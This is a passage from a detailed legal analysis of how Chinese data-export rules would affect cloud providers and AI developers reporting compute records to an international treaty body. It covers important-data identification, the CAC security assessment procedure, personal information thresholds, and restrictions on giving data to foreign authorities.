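The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, which outrank the CAC's Provisions, repeat the rule in slightly different words. Article 37 exempts handlers that identify and declare important data as national rules require, but whose data no authority has declared important. Read strictly, the exemption covers only handlers that have met this duty to identify and declare.

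As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*, the CAC's April 2025 guidance uses the same conditional form. Huld, in *China Clarifies Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules*, also understands the guidance to mean that the company must declare its important data in advance. Liu Jinrui (2024), a researcher at the China Law Society, reached a similar view from the Provisions alone in *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善*. Liu argued that a handler cannot meet its duty just by pointing out that nobody notified it, and that it remains liable if it ignores data that may affect national security or the public interest.

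Failing to report is a separate offence, for which authorities can fine a company 50,000 to 500,000 yuan under Article 57 of the Regulations. If the company refuses to correct the problem, or if a large leak or other serious consequence follows, the fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and the company may lose its licence. A provider could therefore be fined for leaving the data out of its catalogue even if it was right that the export needed no assessment.

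### What the CAC has said since

On 30 May 2025, the CAC explained when it would not punish companies for failing to report important data. According to China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025), failing to identify or report such data is not a violation if the sector has no published identification standard and no authority has told the company to report. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* calls this a safe harbor.

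Under a separate answer on exports, an assessment is mandatory only for data that an authority has confirmed as important, by notifying the company or by public announcement. This is more generous than Article 37 because it omits the condition that the company must first have done its own checking. A company could cite the answer in its defence, but it is only guidance and can't override the Regulations.

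Regulators can also communicate their requirements in meetings or by letter, according to Conventus Law's *An Overview Of The Developments In China's Data Security And Important Data*. An outsider therefore can't tell from public documents whether a regulator has told a provider that its records are important data. If a Chinese provider suddenly stopped sending reports to a treaty body, the body might not learn whether the provider was hiding something or had received a private notice.

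After a notice or announcement, a company that wants to keep exporting the data must apply for an assessment within two months. *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer* (Zhou) reports that in October 2025 the CAC confirmed it would not extend this deadline, even for complex cases. The CAC advised companies to prepare their applications while regulators were still identifying the data.

It is less clear whether exports may continue during those two months. Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) advises stopping them until the assessment is complete. The CAC's answer, in Zhou's translation, gives a deadline for companies that continue to export and does not mention a pause. Arnold & Porter's reading is safer, since it would make little sense for officials to declare data important and then let it leave the country unchecked for two months.

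A treaty that requires regular reporting but relies on official silence could therefore lose a country's reports at short notice. Suppose a provider updates its hardware register every 90 days and receives a notice ten days after an update. If it takes the full two months to apply, it will miss the next update unless the CAC decides within the remaining 20 days or so. In *One Key Take-Away from FAQ on Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2025), R&P China Lawyers expects no retrospective punishment, so the earlier reports should cause the provider no trouble.

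### Whether the telecom guideline ends the protection

The safe harbor applies only to sectors without a published standard, and the CAC named MIIT's telecom guideline as a standard that regulators had already issued. A licensed cloud provider therefore cannot use the safe harbor. If its 12,000-rack campus qualifies as an important facility, the provider has to compare its records with the guideline and report those that match.

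An AI developer without a telecom licence is probably no better off. The CAC's examples also include the industrial-data guideline such a developer would have to consult. According to Conventus Law, that guideline's criteria include AI security and unclassified material used to produce classified documents. A developer that counts as a software company must therefore check its training-run declarations against much vaguer criteria than the telecom ones.

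It is less clear whether a published guideline also counts as a public announcement that all matching data are important. If it does, the campus operator needs an assessment for its inventory even though MIIT has never contacted it. R&P China Lawyers take roughly this view. They think companies have two months to identify their important data and apply after either a sector's rules are published or they receive a direct notice.

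The wording of clause 6.3 supports this argument, because it treats matching data as important without any further decision. There is also a precedent in the car industry. Beijing's 2025 negative list treats data as important if the national car guide specifies them, so a car company there can't wait for individual notice. Article 2 also expressly allows regulators to announce important data publicly, which would achieve little if every company could still insist on individual notice.

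The opposing view starts from the order of events. Lusheng Law Firm's *CAC Reaffirms Identification Rules For Important Data* (2025) describes three steps: the authority publishes or communicates its rules, the company reports its data, and the authority confirms them. Article 29 of the Regulations follows the same order, since it requires authorities to notify companies of, or publish, data they have *confirmed* as important. A guideline belongs to the first step. Whether an inventory meets its criteria depends on facts such as the number of racks and the operator's value, which MIIT may not know until the company reports.

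The car precedent is also weaker than it looks. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) explains that the car guide deals specifically with cross-border transfers and that the CAC helped publish it. MIIT alone issued the telecom guideline, which was not written as an export rule.

Lusheng's reading fits the Regulations better. If publication alone were enough, the regulator's confirmation would have no purpose. But the practical difference is small for a campus inventory. The provider must report the inventory, and its local regulator then has 20 working days to accept or refuse the filing. Acceptance would probably count as confirmation, although MIIT's measures do not say so explicitly. The provider would then gain about a month before the two-month deadline began.

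The difference is larger for job logs, because it is unclear whether the guideline covers them. If a provider lists the logs in its filing, explains its doubts and receives no confirmation that they are important, it has met the condition in Article 37 and can export them with some confidence. A provider that never mentioned the logs can rely only on the fact that the regulator has not said they are important. Reporting a doubtful record is therefore safer, even though the regulator may then confirm that it is important.

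The 2024 rule gives the 400-rack operator the most protection because the guideline does not list the operator's inventory or logs. The operator would still have to check records of defence customers, because the CAC's April 2025 guidance also refers companies to Appendix G of the national standard.

### No exemption covers important data

The Provisions contain several exemptions that might seem useful for compute reporting, but all of them stop at important data.

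Article 3 covers data from international trade, cross-border transport, academic cooperation, and multinational manufacturing and marketing. A cloud provider could use it to send invoices to a foreign customer, but only if they contain neither personal information nor important data. Liu argues that the article creates no new freedom, since China's export rules never covered data outside those two categories. Huld is less sure that this was settled, because the main laws did not say that general data could leave China freely. In her view, the CAC removed a real doubt when it said so in April 2025.

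Article 4 exempts from export procedures personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, provided the processing adds no domestic personal information or important data. If the invented provider's Singapore office collected Singaporean customers' contact details and had staff in China check them, it could send the results back without any procedure. It would lose the exemption if, for example, the staff merged the file with the records of Chinese customers.

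The four exemptions in Article 5 cover only personal information, and the article ends by excluding important data from all of them. Article 6 is the basis for the free-trade zones' negative lists, which are supposed to include important data. Liu notes that Tianjin's list expressly includes any data that a national regulator or the city has identified as important.

Personal information can be important data, even in small amounts. Liu points to the fitness app Strava, whose published map of users' routes revealed the locations of American military bases. He argues that regulators should consider who and what such data concerns as well as how much there is, and should set no minimum quantity for data about people in sensitive posts. Regulators have not adopted this as a general rule. If they did, the names of three contacts at a weapons institute could need an assessment even when the names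 of 60,000 contacts at ordinary companies might need nothing.

### How many people a report may cover

The procedure for exporting personal information that is not important data depends on how many people the information covers, how sensitive it is, and whether the exporter operates critical information infrastructure. The table combines Articles 5, 7 and 8 and leaves out the special exemptions.

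| People whose data the company has exported since 1 January | Ordinary company | Operator of critical information infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, no sensitive details | No procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million, no sensitive details | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more, no sensitive details | Security assessment | Security assessment |
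| Fewer than 10,000, with sensitive details | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 10,000 or more, with sensitive details | Security assessment | Security assessment |

In the invented case, a full registry would export the details of 60,000 contacts. If these are ordinary details such as names, job titles and work telephone numbers, the total is below 100,000 and the provider does not have to complete any procedure. If they include sensitive information about everyone, the total exceeds the limit of 10,000 and the provider needs a full assessment. A registry limited to the 40 largest customers would cover 120 contacts, so the provider would need a standard contract or certification only if the details were sensitive.

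These results hold only if the state has not designated the provider's systems as critical information infrastructure. If it has, the provider needs an assessment even to send the names of 120 contacts abroad, unless a special exemption applies. This could affect the largest cloud companies, whose records a treaty body would most want to see.

A provider with 60,000 contacts could still exceed the limit for exporting ordinary details freely. Real files include owners and directors, and two more people per customer would bring the total to 120,000. The count also includes the company's other exports that year, so a provider that had already sent abroad the details of 50,000 other people would reach 110,000. But the CAC counts each person only once, according to Geopolitechs, and data that leave under one of the special exemptions do not count. If the provider updated its registry every quarter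 and a tenth of the 60,000 contacts changed each time, three updates would add only 18,000 people.

A treaty could keep reports under the limit for sensitive details. With two contacts per customer, the provider could report on 4,999 of its 30,000 customers, or 9,998 people, and still avoid an assessment. But MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) reports on CAC guidance under which a company that crosses a threshold must include in its assessment the data it has already sent under a contract or certification. So adding one more customer would bring all 10,000 people into the assessment.

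### Whether a treaty body could use the lighter procedures

A standard contract is a fixed CAC text that the Chinese exporter signs with the foreign recipient and files with the authorities. If the yearly volume stays within the limits, one filing can cover repeated transfers to the same recipient, which would suit regular reports. However, the contract must name any third party abroad that the recipient will pass the data to. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would share what it learned with the US government, so a contract for customer files would probably have to name that government. A Chinese provider might hesitate to file such a contract, and an international body might refuse to sign one.

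Certification removes the need for the standard contract but involves a technical check, an on-site review and later supervision by an approved institution. Arnold & Porter expect it to suit multinational companies and large platforms that move data within their own group. An inspectorate does not fit that model well, although the rules do not expressly exclude one.

Exporters have other duties even if the numbers are small enough to need no procedure. Under Article 10, they must inform the people whose data they send, obtain their separate consent and assess the effects on them, as the law requires. Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025) reports that companies must do all this before they apply for certification. A provider would have to ask each of the 120 contacts, and anyone who refused would leave a gap in the report, though the customer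 could perhaps name someone else.

The export must also be necessary. In its April 2025 guidance, the CAC asked whether a transfer relates directly to its purpose, affects individuals as little as possible, and keeps the amount of data and the storage period to a minimum. It would be hard to justify exporting the contacts of all 30,000 customers under a treaty that concerns only 40. To rule out hidden runs, inspectors need every customer's usage but seldom the names of its contacts, so that purpose would not readily justify exporting the full registry.

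In July 2026, Shanghai's cyberspace regulator announced a 10 million yuan fine against the travel company Ctrip for exporting personal information without the required assessment. It is the largest fine so far under the cross-border rules, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). In serious cases the law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The regulator did not explain exactly what Ctrip had done wrong, so the case gives little guidance on borderline data.

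### Whether identity numbers are sensitive

Whether a full registry needs an assessment may depend on a single item, the government identity number. The Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. Its examples include biometric data, financial accounts and people's movements, but not identity numbers.

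The newest national standard on the subject, GB/T 45574-2025, took effect in November 2025. Zhou (2026), in *China PIPL*, translates the CAC's January 2026 summary of its list of sensitive information. The list includes photographs of resident identity cards but not the card numbers. The same guidance gives identity cards and passports as examples of personal information. That is weak evidence that they are not sensitive, because the examples also include fingerprints and financial accounts, which clearly are. The omission of card numbers from the sensitive list is better evidence that the numbers are not sensitive, since the drafters could easily have added them.

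Other official documents are stricter. A free-trade zone's negative list on the website of MOFCOM (2025) classes identity numbers in the credit-reporting industry as sensitive. Its section on equipment makers covers data more like a cloud provider's files. That section treats the names, telephone numbers, email addresses and job titles of suppliers' contacts as ordinary, but the identity documents of those contacts and of the companies' legal representatives as sensitive. The list also treats job applicants' dates of birth and addresses as ordinary, whereas China Briefing's article on Ctrip includes addresses among sensitive data.

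A typed identity number on its own is probably ordinary information under the national standard, while a scan of the card is sensitive. But the customer files that Egan and Heim propose would combine the number with other personal details. Someone could use that combination for fraud, so it comes closer to meeting the law's general test of harm. The standard is only a recommendation, and an official could depart from it. With 60,000 people in the file, a careful provider would either apply for an assessment or leave the numbers out.

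A treaty may lose little by leaving out identity documents. The provider could check each document in China and report only that the check succeeded, along with the company's name and registration number, which are not personal information. But inspectors could not then match one person across several providers, which they might need to do to discover that one developer had split a run among shell companies.

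The standard also treats occupations unsuitable for public disclosure as sensitive. If a contact works at a defence customer such as a weapons institute, their job title could therefore be sensitive even if the file contains no identity number.

### Whether reporting to an inspector fits an exemption

If the report covers too many people, the provider might look for an exemption based on the purpose of the transfer. The best-known exemption covers transfers needed for a contract to which the individual is a party. A cloud customer's contact person is usually not a party, because the customer is a company. The provider also doesn't need to inform a treaty body in order to rent out chips. In October 2025 the CAC rejected a similar argument about people in China who book Chinese hotels. The guest is a party to the contract, but the hotel can perform it without sending the booking abroad.

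The exemption for managing staff across borders does not apply either, since the contacts work for other companies. The emergency exemption is for protecting people's lives, health and property, so it might cover an urgent warning about one dangerous system, but not a quarterly report.

The 2024 Regulations added an exemption that comes closer. Article 35 allows a company to export personal information when it needs to do so to perform a statutory duty. A foreign law or a private agreement with an inspectorate would probably not create such a duty, because otherwise a foreign government could override China's export rules by passing a law. A Chinese law requiring cloud providers to report large customers to an international body very likely would create one. Article 36 also allows companies to export personal information under the conditions set in treaties that China has joined.

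Both articles cover only personal information. A Chinese reporting law could therefore exempt the names of 120 contacts from the usual procedures, but the campus inventory in the same report would still need a security assessment once an authority had declared it important.

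## How the state's security assessment would handle compute records

The CAC has carried out security assessments since September 2022 under its Measures for Security Assessment of Outbound Data Transfers. Its 2024 Provisions changed which exports need an assessment and how long an approval lasts, but left most of the procedure unchanged. The procedure suits a company that sends the same kinds of data for years to the same business partner, which is a very different recipient from a treaty body.

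Suppose MIIT has notified the developer in the invented case that its training-run declaration is important data. MIIT probably wouldn't do this for an ordinary commercial run of that size, but it might for a larger one. The developer wants to send the declaration to an international compute registry in Geneva, which collects declarations from many countries and shares them with its member governments. The campus inventory would go through the same steps as the declaration.

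### From self-assessment to decision

The developer must first do its own risk assessment. The *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, require it to examine whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data are, whether the registry can protect them, and how likely a leak or onward transfer is. The developer then submits its findings with an application letter and the legal document it intends to sign with the registry, so the two sides have to agree on a text before the CAC has reviewed it. Han Kun's lawyers noted in March 2024 that companies can file online.

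| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Provincial cyberspace office | 5 working days |
| Decision to accept the application | CAC | 7 working days |
| Review and result | CAC, with ministries, provincial offices and specialised agencies | 45 working days, or longer in complicated cases |
| Request for reconsideration | Developer | Within 15 working days of the result |

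The steps up to the result add up to 57 working days, or about 80 calendar days if there are no public holidays. A developer that applied on the first day of the 60-day training run in the example would finish the run before it had permission to report it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the report before the run starts. The CAC can also extend the review, and the measures set no limit on the extension.

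MIIT would very likely take part in the review, since it regulates the sector. In that case, the ministry that had declared the data important would also help decide whether the data could leave the country. If the CAC refuses, the developer can ask it to reconsider, but the second decision is final. The measures give the registry and other treaty members no right to object.

The delay matters less if one approval covers many reports. According to *China releases updated guidelines on data outbound security management*, from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, an approval now lasts three years instead of two. If nothing significant has changed by then, the company can apply for an extension without repeating the whole assessment. A developer could therefore apply once for all its declarations of one kind, and a provider that updates its hardware register every 90 days could send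 about twelve updates under one approval.

Article 14 requires a new application if certain changes occur during those three years. These include changes to the purpose, method, scope or type of data that affect its security, a longer storage period abroad, new data laws in the recipient's country, a change in who controls either side, and changes to the legal document. The article does not mention an increase in quantity alone. A provider whose cluster grew from 10,000 to 20,000 accelerators might therefore keep its approval, although a catch-all clause allows the CAC to require a new application. But if treaty members lowered the reporting threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the scope of the reports would change, and many Chinese developers might have to reapply at once.

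### A training-run declaration under the review criteria

Reviewers must consider whether a transfer is lawful, proper and necessary. The developer would find it hard to show necessity if it reported voluntarily, because it can train and sell its model without reporting to a registry. A treaty that China had joined would largely establish that the report as a whole was necessary, but officials could still question particular items. For example, the registry needs the cluster's exact address if inspectors will visit it, but otherwise the city might be enough.

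The CAC also reviews the data laws and cybersecurity of the country where the recipient is located. For a company in Geneva, that would mean Swiss law. International organisations usually have some immunity from the law of their host country, so Swiss data rules might not bind the registry. Immunity would help protect the declarations from seizure by Swiss authorities, but it would also leave no national regulator to enforce their protection. The CAC would have to judge the registry's own security rules. The measures also require it to compare the recipient's level of protection with what Chinese laws and mandatory standards require.

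If the registry passed declarations to Washington, Chinese officials would probably worry more about American law than Swiss law. They would be unlikely to view the US government favourably, since it already restricts chip exports to China.

A declaration is only a few lines long, so its scale would hardly matter. Its sensitivity would matter more, since MIIT would already have decided that a leak could endanger national security. The registry would also be an attractive target for spies because it would hold declarations from many countries. The developer could reduce the damage from a leak by reporting a range instead of an exact total. "Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP" would show that the hypothetical run was below a threshold of 10²⁵, while revealing less about how efficiently the developer uses its hardware. The declaration would also have to omit the exact duration or number of accelerators,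 which a reader could use to narrow the range.

Onward transfer would probably be the hardest criterion to satisfy, because the registry would exist partly to inform other governments. Article 9 requires the legal document to restrict how the recipient passes data on, but does not require a ban. The document could limit access to named governments and allow them to use the declarations only to verify the treaty. Such a limit would be difficult to enforce, because an American official who had read a declaration would find it hard to disregard when drafting chip controls.

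The CAC must also check that the transfer complies with other Chinese laws, including the separate rules that require approval for giving data to foreign authorities. A voluntary declaration would probably fail the necessity test. If China had joined a treaty that required the declaration, it would have a reasonable chance of passing, depending mostly on how far the CAC trusted the limits on onward transfer.

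### Contracts and unexpected requests

The measures allow either a commercial contract or "another document with legal effect", which could include a memorandum between the developer and the registry. The required terms suit companies better than international organisations, because the document must cover liability for breaches and how disputes are settled, and an international organisation is usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. The two sides could agree on arbitration, but the registry's member governments might object to paying damages to a company the registry inspects.

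The document must also cover changes in control of the recipient. This would normally mean a company takeover, but for a registry the nearest equivalent would be a new member government or a change in voting rules. A change of control can also require a new application, so an official could argue that each new member reopens every Chinese approval. The negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which governments might join and what they would be allowed to see.

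The Network Data Security Management Regulations create another problem. According to Conventus Law, they require a company that provides important data to another data handler to supervise whether the recipient meets its obligations, and to keep records of the transfer for at least three years. A cloud provider has no realistic way to audit an international inspectorate as it would a supplier. The Chinese government, as a treaty member, would be better placed to do so, but the Regulations put the duty on the company.

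The procedure is least suitable for unexpected requests. For example, an inspector who had the developer's declaration and bill might ask for the job log to check the utilisation. If the log was important data and the CAC had approved only declarations and bills, exporting it would take a new application and perhaps another 80 days. That delay might be acceptable for a run that had already finished, but it would be too long if inspectors wanted to stop an illegal run in progress.

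In its first application, a provider could include every record an inspector might request, but it would then have to show why it was necessary to export records nobody had yet requested. The CAC might more readily accept a narrow list, such as start times and average utilisation for jobs under investigation, than all the logs of a 12,000-rack campus.

Under Article 17, the CAC can also order a company to stop an approved transfer that no longer meets the requirements. The order goes to the company, and the measures do not require anyone to inform the recipient. China could therefore interrupt reporting without formally leaving the treaty. Other members might reasonably want the treaty to require notice and an explanation when this happens.

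### How earlier applications fared

In April 2025 the CAC disclosed that it had completed 298 security assessments by that March. MLex's *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says* (2025) reports that 44 of them involved important data and that seven of those (15.9%) failed. The other 254 presumably concerned only personal information, so they don't belong in the failure rate for important data.

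The CAC refused a larger share of items than of applications. The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and Loeb & Loeb report that the CAC allowed 325 of them (63.9%) to leave China. It did not approve the other 184 (36.1%). The CAC did not publish which applications those 184 items came from. If they all came from the seven applications that failed, those seven would have averaged 26 items each, compared with about nine for the rest. It seems more likely that the CAC allowed some companies to export only part of what they had asked for.

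Partial approval could be a serious problem for a treaty, even though a company that wants to send ten types of data to its parent may manage with seven. If the CAC allowed a declaration's duration and FLOP total to be sent abroad but removed the site and the number of accelerators, inspectors would have nothing to check the total against.

The CAC does not appear to have published a newer breakdown for important data. The 298 assessments were 13 more than at the end of 2024, according to MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025). At that pace, assessing applications from fifty cloud providers would take almost a year. The small increase may reflect weak demand after the CAC relaxed its rules in 2024, so the agency could perhaps work faster. A cloud group can also file one application for similar transfers by its affiliates in China, but unrelated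 providers would each have to file their own.

These results are weak evidence of how the CAC would treat compute records. Even if the 44 applications were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. They were not random, because companies chose to apply and had little reason to pay for an application they expected to fail. The CAC has not described the data in each application or explained its refusals, so it is unclear whether any of the applications concerned computing. Most recipients of the data were probably foreign parent companies, affiliates or business partners.

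The CAC can also judge ordinary applications one at a time, since approving one carmaker does not oblige it to approve another. But it would probably treat compute reports as a single question of national policy. Most applications would pass if the leadership supported the agreement, and perhaps none would if it did not. The 16% failure rate among commercial applicants is therefore a poor estimate of any one developer's chances. The figures do show that important data can leave China legally, as the CAC pointed out when it published them.

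### Duties after data are confirmed as important

A company takes on further duties once an authority confirms that its data are important, even if it never exports them. The main duty is a yearly risk assessment. Unlike the outbound security assessment, it covers how the company handles important data in general, and the company sends a report to its regulator but does not need approval to continue.

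MIIT already required holders of important data in its own sector to assess their risks every year. The Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment, which the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued together, set common rules for all sectors from 20 August 2026. According to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026), a summary by an international law firm, holders of important data must also reassess their risks when the security of the data changes significantly. They must report to their sector regulator within 20 working days of finishing the yearly assessment. The measures encourage companies that hold only general data to assess their risks at least every three years.

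The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, but it can't use the same assessor more than three times in a row. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026) shows that the final text is easier on companies than the December 2025 draft. It gives them 20 working days to report instead of 10 and drops a compulsory report template. Regulators may require a certified assessor in high-risk cases but no longer have to.

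For the campus operator, the assessment would cover every system that holds a copy of its inventory and the risk of someone combining the inventory with other data. The operator must keep its report for at least three years. According to the official summary of the measures, the CAC collects the reports and shares them with the telecom, police and state security authorities. State security officials could therefore learn that a provider was sending its inventory to a foreign body even if they had not reviewed the original application.

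If regulators find that a company's handling of important data may endanger national security, they can order it to correct the problem. If it doesn't, they can make it stop processing the data. A cloud provider could stop sending reports abroad with little trouble, but it could hardly run a data centre without keeping a hardware inventory.

For now, a provider that exports its inventory should expect to do both the yearly assessment and the outbound assessment, even though they cover some of the same risks. The draft measures would have let authorities recognise the results of several overlapping reviews, but not those of outbound assessments. Geopolitechs notes that Article 52 of the 2024 Regulations calls for closer coordination between the two assessments but provides for mutual recognition only between the yearly assessment and tests under China's network security grading scheme.

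The 2024 Regulations also require a company to assess the risks and check the recipient's record of compliance before sharing important data with another organisation, even inside China. If a merger, split or bankruptcy could affect the data's security, the company must tell the authorities what it will do with the data and who will receive it. These duties give companies a reason to hope that regulators will not classify their inventories and logs as important data, whatever the companies think of a treaty.

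### Penalties and recent enforcement

Article 46 of the Data Security Law sets fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan for exporting important data illegally. In serious cases the fine is 1 million to 10 million yuan, and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licence. They can also fine each responsible manager up to 1 million yuan. A company that deliberately gives false information in its application fails the assessment and may face further liability. According to CMS, skipping the yearly risk assessment can also lead to a fine of up to 10 million yuan in serious cases.

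The maximum fines for personal information can be much higher. A cloud company with a yearly turnover of 10 billion yuan could be fined up to 5% of that, or 500 million yuan, which is fifty times the maximum under Article 46. The provider in the invented case could therefore be fined far more for illegally exporting its customers' contact details than for exporting the inventory of its largest campus, though losing its licence would probably hurt it more than either fine.

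The 10 million yuan fine against Ctrip in July 2026 concerned personal information, not important data, but it shows that regulators will punish a company for skipping a required assessment. China Briefing explains that under the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators normally start with a warning and an order to correct the problem, and can fine a company up to 1 million yuan if it refuses. Ctrip's fine was ten times that limit even though the company cooperated and made the required corrections, so the regulator must have considered the case serious.

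The Dior case of 2025 also involved personal information. Police investigated the company after a data leak and found that it had skipped the export procedures, had not properly informed its customers or obtained their separate consent, and had not encrypted the data. A cloud provider could be investigated similarly if hackers stole its customer files from a treaty registry.

Conventus Law notes that authorities can reduce or waive a penalty under the 2024 Regulations if a company promptly corrects its mistake and removes or limits the harm. Removing or limiting the harm would be difficult after an unauthorised report to a treaty body. The provider could stop sending data and ask the registry to delete what it had received, but the member governments would still know what they had read.

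## When the recipient is a foreign authority

A record can need approval because of who receives it, even if it is only general data. The operator of the 400-rack site could probably email a job log to a customer in Singapore without approval. If it emailed the same log to an American agency investigating chip smuggling, it would need approval first. The rules on foreign authorities apply to any quantity of data. The exemptions in the CAC's 2024 Provisions don't remove this requirement, because they only waive the CAC's own export procedures.

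### Three rules with the same ban

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is the broadest of these rules. In the English text on the UN disarmament research institute's Cyber Policy Portal, organisations and individuals in China "shall not provide data stored within the territory" to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without approval. Lawyers at Han Kun called this a "blanket approval requirement" that brought clarity after the piecemeal rules of earlier laws.

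Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal information. In *Chapter III (Art. 38–43)*, an English text from the privacy compliance company Prighter, a handler "shall not provide the personal information stored within the territory" to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without approval. MIIT's data security measures contain a similar clause on foreign enforcement bodies for industry, telecom and radio.

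| Rule | Who must obey it | Data covered | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any organisation or individual in China | All data stored in China | "Competent authorities", not named |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Handlers of personal information | Personal information stored in China | "Competent authority", not named |
| MIIT's measures, Article 21 | Handlers in MIIT's sector | Industrial, telecom and radio data stored in China | MIIT |

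Article 36 also binds individuals, so an engineer who answers a foreign investigator's email could personally break the law. The article covers multinational companies with operations in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). A foreign cloud company's Shanghai office therefore needs the same approval as a Chinese company.

The ordinary security assessment has a timetable, but none of the three rules sets a deadline or describes an application form. A cloud provider would sensibly start with MIIT, which at least has a clear power to approve, but the provider could not tell a foreign authority when to expect an answer.

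According to Clifford Chance, the authorities can punish a breach of Article 36 by fining the company up to 5 million yuan, shutting down its business or revoking its licences. They can also penalise the people in charge.

### Which bodies count as law enforcement

None of the rules defines "law enforcement body". Clifford Chance asked in 2021 whether tax, competition and financial regulators would qualify as one when companies file documents with them, and found no clear answer. Chinese authorities do not appear to have published a definition since.

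The Chinese term 执法机构 is wider than the English "law enforcement agency", which suggests police and prosecutors. Chinese officials also use 执法 for the work of market regulators, tax offices and other agencies that inspect and fine companies. MIIT's clause is good evidence for the wider meaning, because a foreign telecom or radio enforcement body is normally a regulator rather than a police force.

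An export-control agency very likely counts as a foreign authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, writes US chip export rules and also investigates and penalises companies that break them. A Chinese provider would struggle to argue that it needs no approval to send the bureau an inventory with serial numbers. The inventory might also need a security assessment, because it could be important data. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes data on key components in technology supply chains as "highly likely" to be important data, if not state secrets.

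An AI regulator probably counts as a foreign authority if it can demand information and punish companies. A government research institute that tests models only when developers invite it has no such powers, so a company could reasonably treat it as an ordinary recipient. That treatment would be harder to defend if the institute passed its findings to a regulator.

An international secretariat is the hardest case. The Chinese text of Article 36 refers to the bodies of a foreign country (外国), and an international organisation does not belong to one country. If the registry in Geneva only stored and compared declarations, it would probably fall outside the article's literal wording. But if it shared them with the US government, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides, a Chinese official could see the registry as a channel to American export-control officials.

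*China's Decrees 834 and 835* (2026), a commentary by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, says it is unclear whether Chinese law covers indirect disclosure of this kind. Its example is a Chinese supplier whose business partner forwards tracing documents to US customs. The registry seems a riskier recipient than the business partner, because a foreign government's access to the data would be written into the registry's rules in advance.

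### Regular reports and answers to investigators

The first sentence of Article 36 governs how Chinese authorities handle "requests for data" from foreign bodies. The second bans unapproved disclosure and does not mention requests. If the second sentence is read with the first, the ban covers only answers to requests. If it is read on its own, the ban would also cover a company's routine quarterly report.

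The Chambers guide takes a middle position, describing the article as covering data given to foreign governments or courts in connection with law enforcement or judicial proceedings. A quarterly report would normally have no such connection. The literal reading would also require approval for each customs declaration or tax return that a Chinese company files abroad using records kept in China, which Beijing is unlikely to expect.

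Inspectors would want compute reports mainly to find violations, which is not true of most tax returns. An official who wanted to stop the reports could therefore argue that every one of them is part of law enforcement. The narrower reading is better for routine reports in general, but a company should not rely on it when reporting to an agency that also enforces chip controls.

The position changes once a foreign authority asks about a particular run. Suppose the developer in the invented case files its declaration as a routine report, and the authority then doubts the 40% utilisation figure and asks for the job log. On almost any reading, the developer or its provider would need approval to provide the log. A reporting scheme could therefore run for years without approvals, then stall the first time an inspector needed to verify a report.

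### Records that a foreign subsidiary can open

Article 36 binds organisations and individuals in China. A Chinese cloud company's Dutch subsidiary is not in China, but its staff may be able to open job logs on the parent's servers in Beijing. A European regulator could ask the subsidiary for those logs without involving the parent.

A dispute of this kind began in April 2024, when European Commission officials inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. They were acting under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which targets subsidies from non-EU governments that distort competition in Europe. The officials asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent's servers in China and that the parent was responsible for answering the request. They then went to court,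 citing Articles 36 and 41 and the secrecy law.

Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, describes the dispute as a clash between the EU's test, which is who controls the data, and China's, which is where the data are. Under China's test, it doesn't matter that the company receiving the demand is Polish or Dutch.

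The text of Article 36 is narrower than that test because it applies only when someone in China provides the data. If an engineer in Beijing exports the log for the Dutch office to hand over, she and her employer fairly clearly provide it. If a Dutch employee downloads the log without help, the parent can say it gave the regulator nothing. But the parent had given its Dutch staff access, which the CAC treats as an outbound transfer, and an official could argue that the parent provided the log through its subsidiary.

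A provider can avoid much of this problem by storing European customers' logs in Europe and closing its foreign offices' access to mainland logs. Article 36 does not apply to data that were never in China. It is less clear whether it applies to logs that the provider has already sent abroad for another reason. Clifford Chance raised that question in 2021 and found no answer.

### How courts have treated the articles

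In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), Nuctech asked the EU General Court to temporarily halt the inspection and the data requests. The court's president refused in August 2024. The subsidiaries had not explained why Chinese law bound companies established in the EU, or why they could not open the mailboxes from their own laptops. The Chinese provisions prohibited only unapproved disclosure, and Nuctech had not shown that anyone had requested approval.

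The threat of punishment in China did not persuade the court either. It found that the penalties were mostly fines, which a company can recover later as damages. Nuctech said the secrecy law carried a risk of up to seven years in prison, but it had not shown that the mailboxes contained any state secrets. The court also held that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use another country's rules to resist EU law.

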